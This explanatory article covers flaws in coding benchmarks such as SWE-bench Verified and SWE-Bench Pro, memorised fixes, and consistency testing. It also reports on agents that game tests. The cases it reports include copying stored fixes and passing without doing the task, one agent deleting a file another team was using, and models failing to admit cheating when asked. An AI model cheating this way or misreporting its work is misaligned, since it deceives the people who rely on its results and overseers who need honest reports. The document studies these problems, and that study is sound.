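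By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix with another name failed.
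- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One problem came from a change that had fixed three bugs, but its description covered only one.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them legitimately, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, 2.7 points above the best score at the time. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. o3 could solve those consistently, so their tests were evidently passable, but some may have been too lenient.

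Faulty tests of this kind lower the score of a model that works only from the description and favor one that has seen the original fix and so can reproduce the right function name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one of them, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that was not in the description. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the developers had added this option around version 4.1 or 4.2.

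OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, in up to 15 turns. All three reproduced fixes or problem text for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, when given only a problem's ID. GPT-5 had the original fixes and might have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the questions for hints, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

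This shows that some of the problems were in the models' training data. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 each model could recall, so the audit does not show how much this raised their scores. Deleting every copy of the benchmark from the training data would not have prevented this, because the fixes are also in the projects' public code.

### The second SWE-bench audit

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

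In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks broken. In a second review, five engineers examined each task, and the count was 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

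If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can contribute at most 70 percentage points, so a score of 80.3% must include at least 10.3 points from broken tasks. The table shows the same calculation for each count.

| Source of the count | Broken tasks | Most that sound tasks can contribute | Least that broken tasks contributed to 80.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 72.6 points | 7.7 points |
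| OpenAI's overall estimate | 30% | 70 points | 10.3 points |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 65.9 points | 14.4 points |

These are minimums. If the model solved 90% of the sound tasks, the broken ones contributed 17.3 points by the 30% estimate.

Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests cover too little to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Even if the model passed all of these, 5.0 points by the engineers' count and 3.6 by the agents' must have come from other broken tasks, which had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. A model can pass such a task by guessing what the original programmer did, or by remembering or finding the fix. Reviewers may also have misjudged some tasks that were merely ambiguous.

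Tests that are too strict lower scores and tests that are too lenient raise them, so the total can look plausible even when many tasks are faulty. Suppose 70 of 100 tasks have sound tests, 15 have tests that are too strict and 15 have tests that are too lenient. A model that solves 80% of the sound tasks, none of the too-strict ones and all of the too-lenient ones scores 71. An equally skilled model that has memorised the fixes for the too-strict tasks scores 86.

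The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a strict hidden test that required two spaces in a piece of text where the instructions asked for one. The article also reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models copied the fix from a project's stored history.

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, and the order of the leading agents changed. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The same Codex agent had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, so OpenAI stood to gain from the test's removal, but Artificial Analysis had acted before OpenAI did and for its own reason.

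### Agents that pass without doing the task

Copying a stored fix is a form of reward hacking, or cheating, in which an agent gets credit in a way that the task's designers did not intend. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that results on this measure range from under 1% to more than 60% for late 2026 models.

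The British government's AI Security Institute found less variation. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates between 9% and 14% for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, with 475 runs each. These figures can't be compared with Gray Swan's because the tasks and definitions differ. Some forms of cheating have nothing to do with benchmark scores. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent freed up disk space by deleting a file that another team was still using.

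Instructions make a large difference to how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any other agent's work.

Measuring how much cheating adds to a score requires reading the record of each run. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, did this for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but 26.1% when only honest solutions counted. Earlier audits of cybersecurity tests had found far less cheating, in 0.3% of all runs in one audit and 3.4% of successful runs in another. With the strictest instructions against cheating, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Each model tried each task only once per set of instructions, so the averages are more reliable than the figures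 for individual models.

Asking agents whether they cheated is not a good substitute for reading the records. UK AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

### One right answer or sixteen

A score can also mislead when the questions are new and the model answers them without cheating, because it usually counts one attempt at one version of each question. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They gave each of 18 models six attempts at every question. Each model was trained before the test and stayed the same across attempts, so differences between its attempts did not come from random seeds in training.

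They measured consistency as the chance that four attempts drawn at random from the six are all correct. If c of the six are correct, this chance is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that is right on five of the six attempts has an 83% chance of being right on one random attempt, but only a 5/15, or 33%, chance of being right on all four. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a group gives the chance of being right on all 16 attempts. The table shows some of the averages.

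| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen tries must be correct. The gap grows partly because small error rates add up over many tries. If every attempt failed independently, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because it tended to fail the same questions every time.

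In only 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle in which the researchers had changed a key condition. Errors in reading images accounted for 73%. Memorised answers are therefore a minor cause of failure on this test, although the percentages are approximate because an AI model classified the errors.

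The results do not describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The study also has no equivalent figure for people, who each made one attempt at one question per group and were right 90.8% of the time. At that accuracy, a person whose errors were independent would answer all four questions in a group correctly only 68% of the time.

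### Progress on questions that nobody could have leaked

New and private questions also provide evidence that models have improved. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions before Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and about 80% of the questions remain private. Claude Fable 5.2 was 7.7 points more accurate than 5.1 on one try, and its chance of being right on all 16 tries was 24 points higher. GPT-6.2 Astra led GPT-6 Astra by 9 points on all 16 tries. Memorised answers can hardly explain these gains, though training on similar puzzles might contribute.

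Open problems are even harder to contaminate, because nobody has an answer to leak. Kelly and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof, from November 2026, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A result like this shows what AI can do at its best, but it does not make an 80% score on a faulty coding test more accurate.

### Private, dated and expert-written tests

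Keeping a test private is the simplest protection against memorised answers. Gray Swan does this with all its benchmarks. But to score a company's model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the company's servers. Zhang and colleagues assumed that companies do not train on such questions, and held back a few extra problems in case that assumption was wrong. A company that can submit many versions of a model may also overfit a test it has never seen, or publish its luckiest result, as happened on Chatbot Arena.

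Keeping a test set private also makes its errors harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could identify the broken SWE-bench tasks because they had access to the tests and the original fixes. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, acknowledges that its private test set makes results harder to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues found a reasonable compromise by promising to publish GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Outsiders could then check the questions after the benchmark had served most of its purpose.

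A dated test uses questions written after a model's training data end. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used questions about company reports that had stayed off the public web until late 2025, and compared models with earlier and later training data to look for contamination. It warns that a new benchmark may be partly contaminated within months, so its makers have to keep replacing the questions. The replacements may differ in difficulty from the originals, as Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet pictures did.

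Test questions are easy to replace when they are generated automatically, but the generator's patterns can leak even if the questions do not. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the generator private. Otherwise, evaluators should train a simple model on the public examples and report its score as a baseline.

After the second audit, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write to test models. The programmers behind SWE-bench's tasks had written their tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. An expert who writes the task and its tests together can avoid this problem. OpenAI's example is GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results.

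Expert work is expensive and still needs checking. Zhang and colleagues kept 57% of the problems people wrote for them, and Kelly and colleagues kept 43% of their groups of questions. OpenAI found faults in 82 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, even though three engineers had already reviewed every problem in the benchmark.

None of these tests removes the advantage a model gets from practice on similar tasks. Fine-tuning all models equally removes it, but outsiders can do this only with models they can train. For agents, evaluators also have to block access to published solutions and read the records of successful runs, since an expert's private task can still have a grader an agent can fool.
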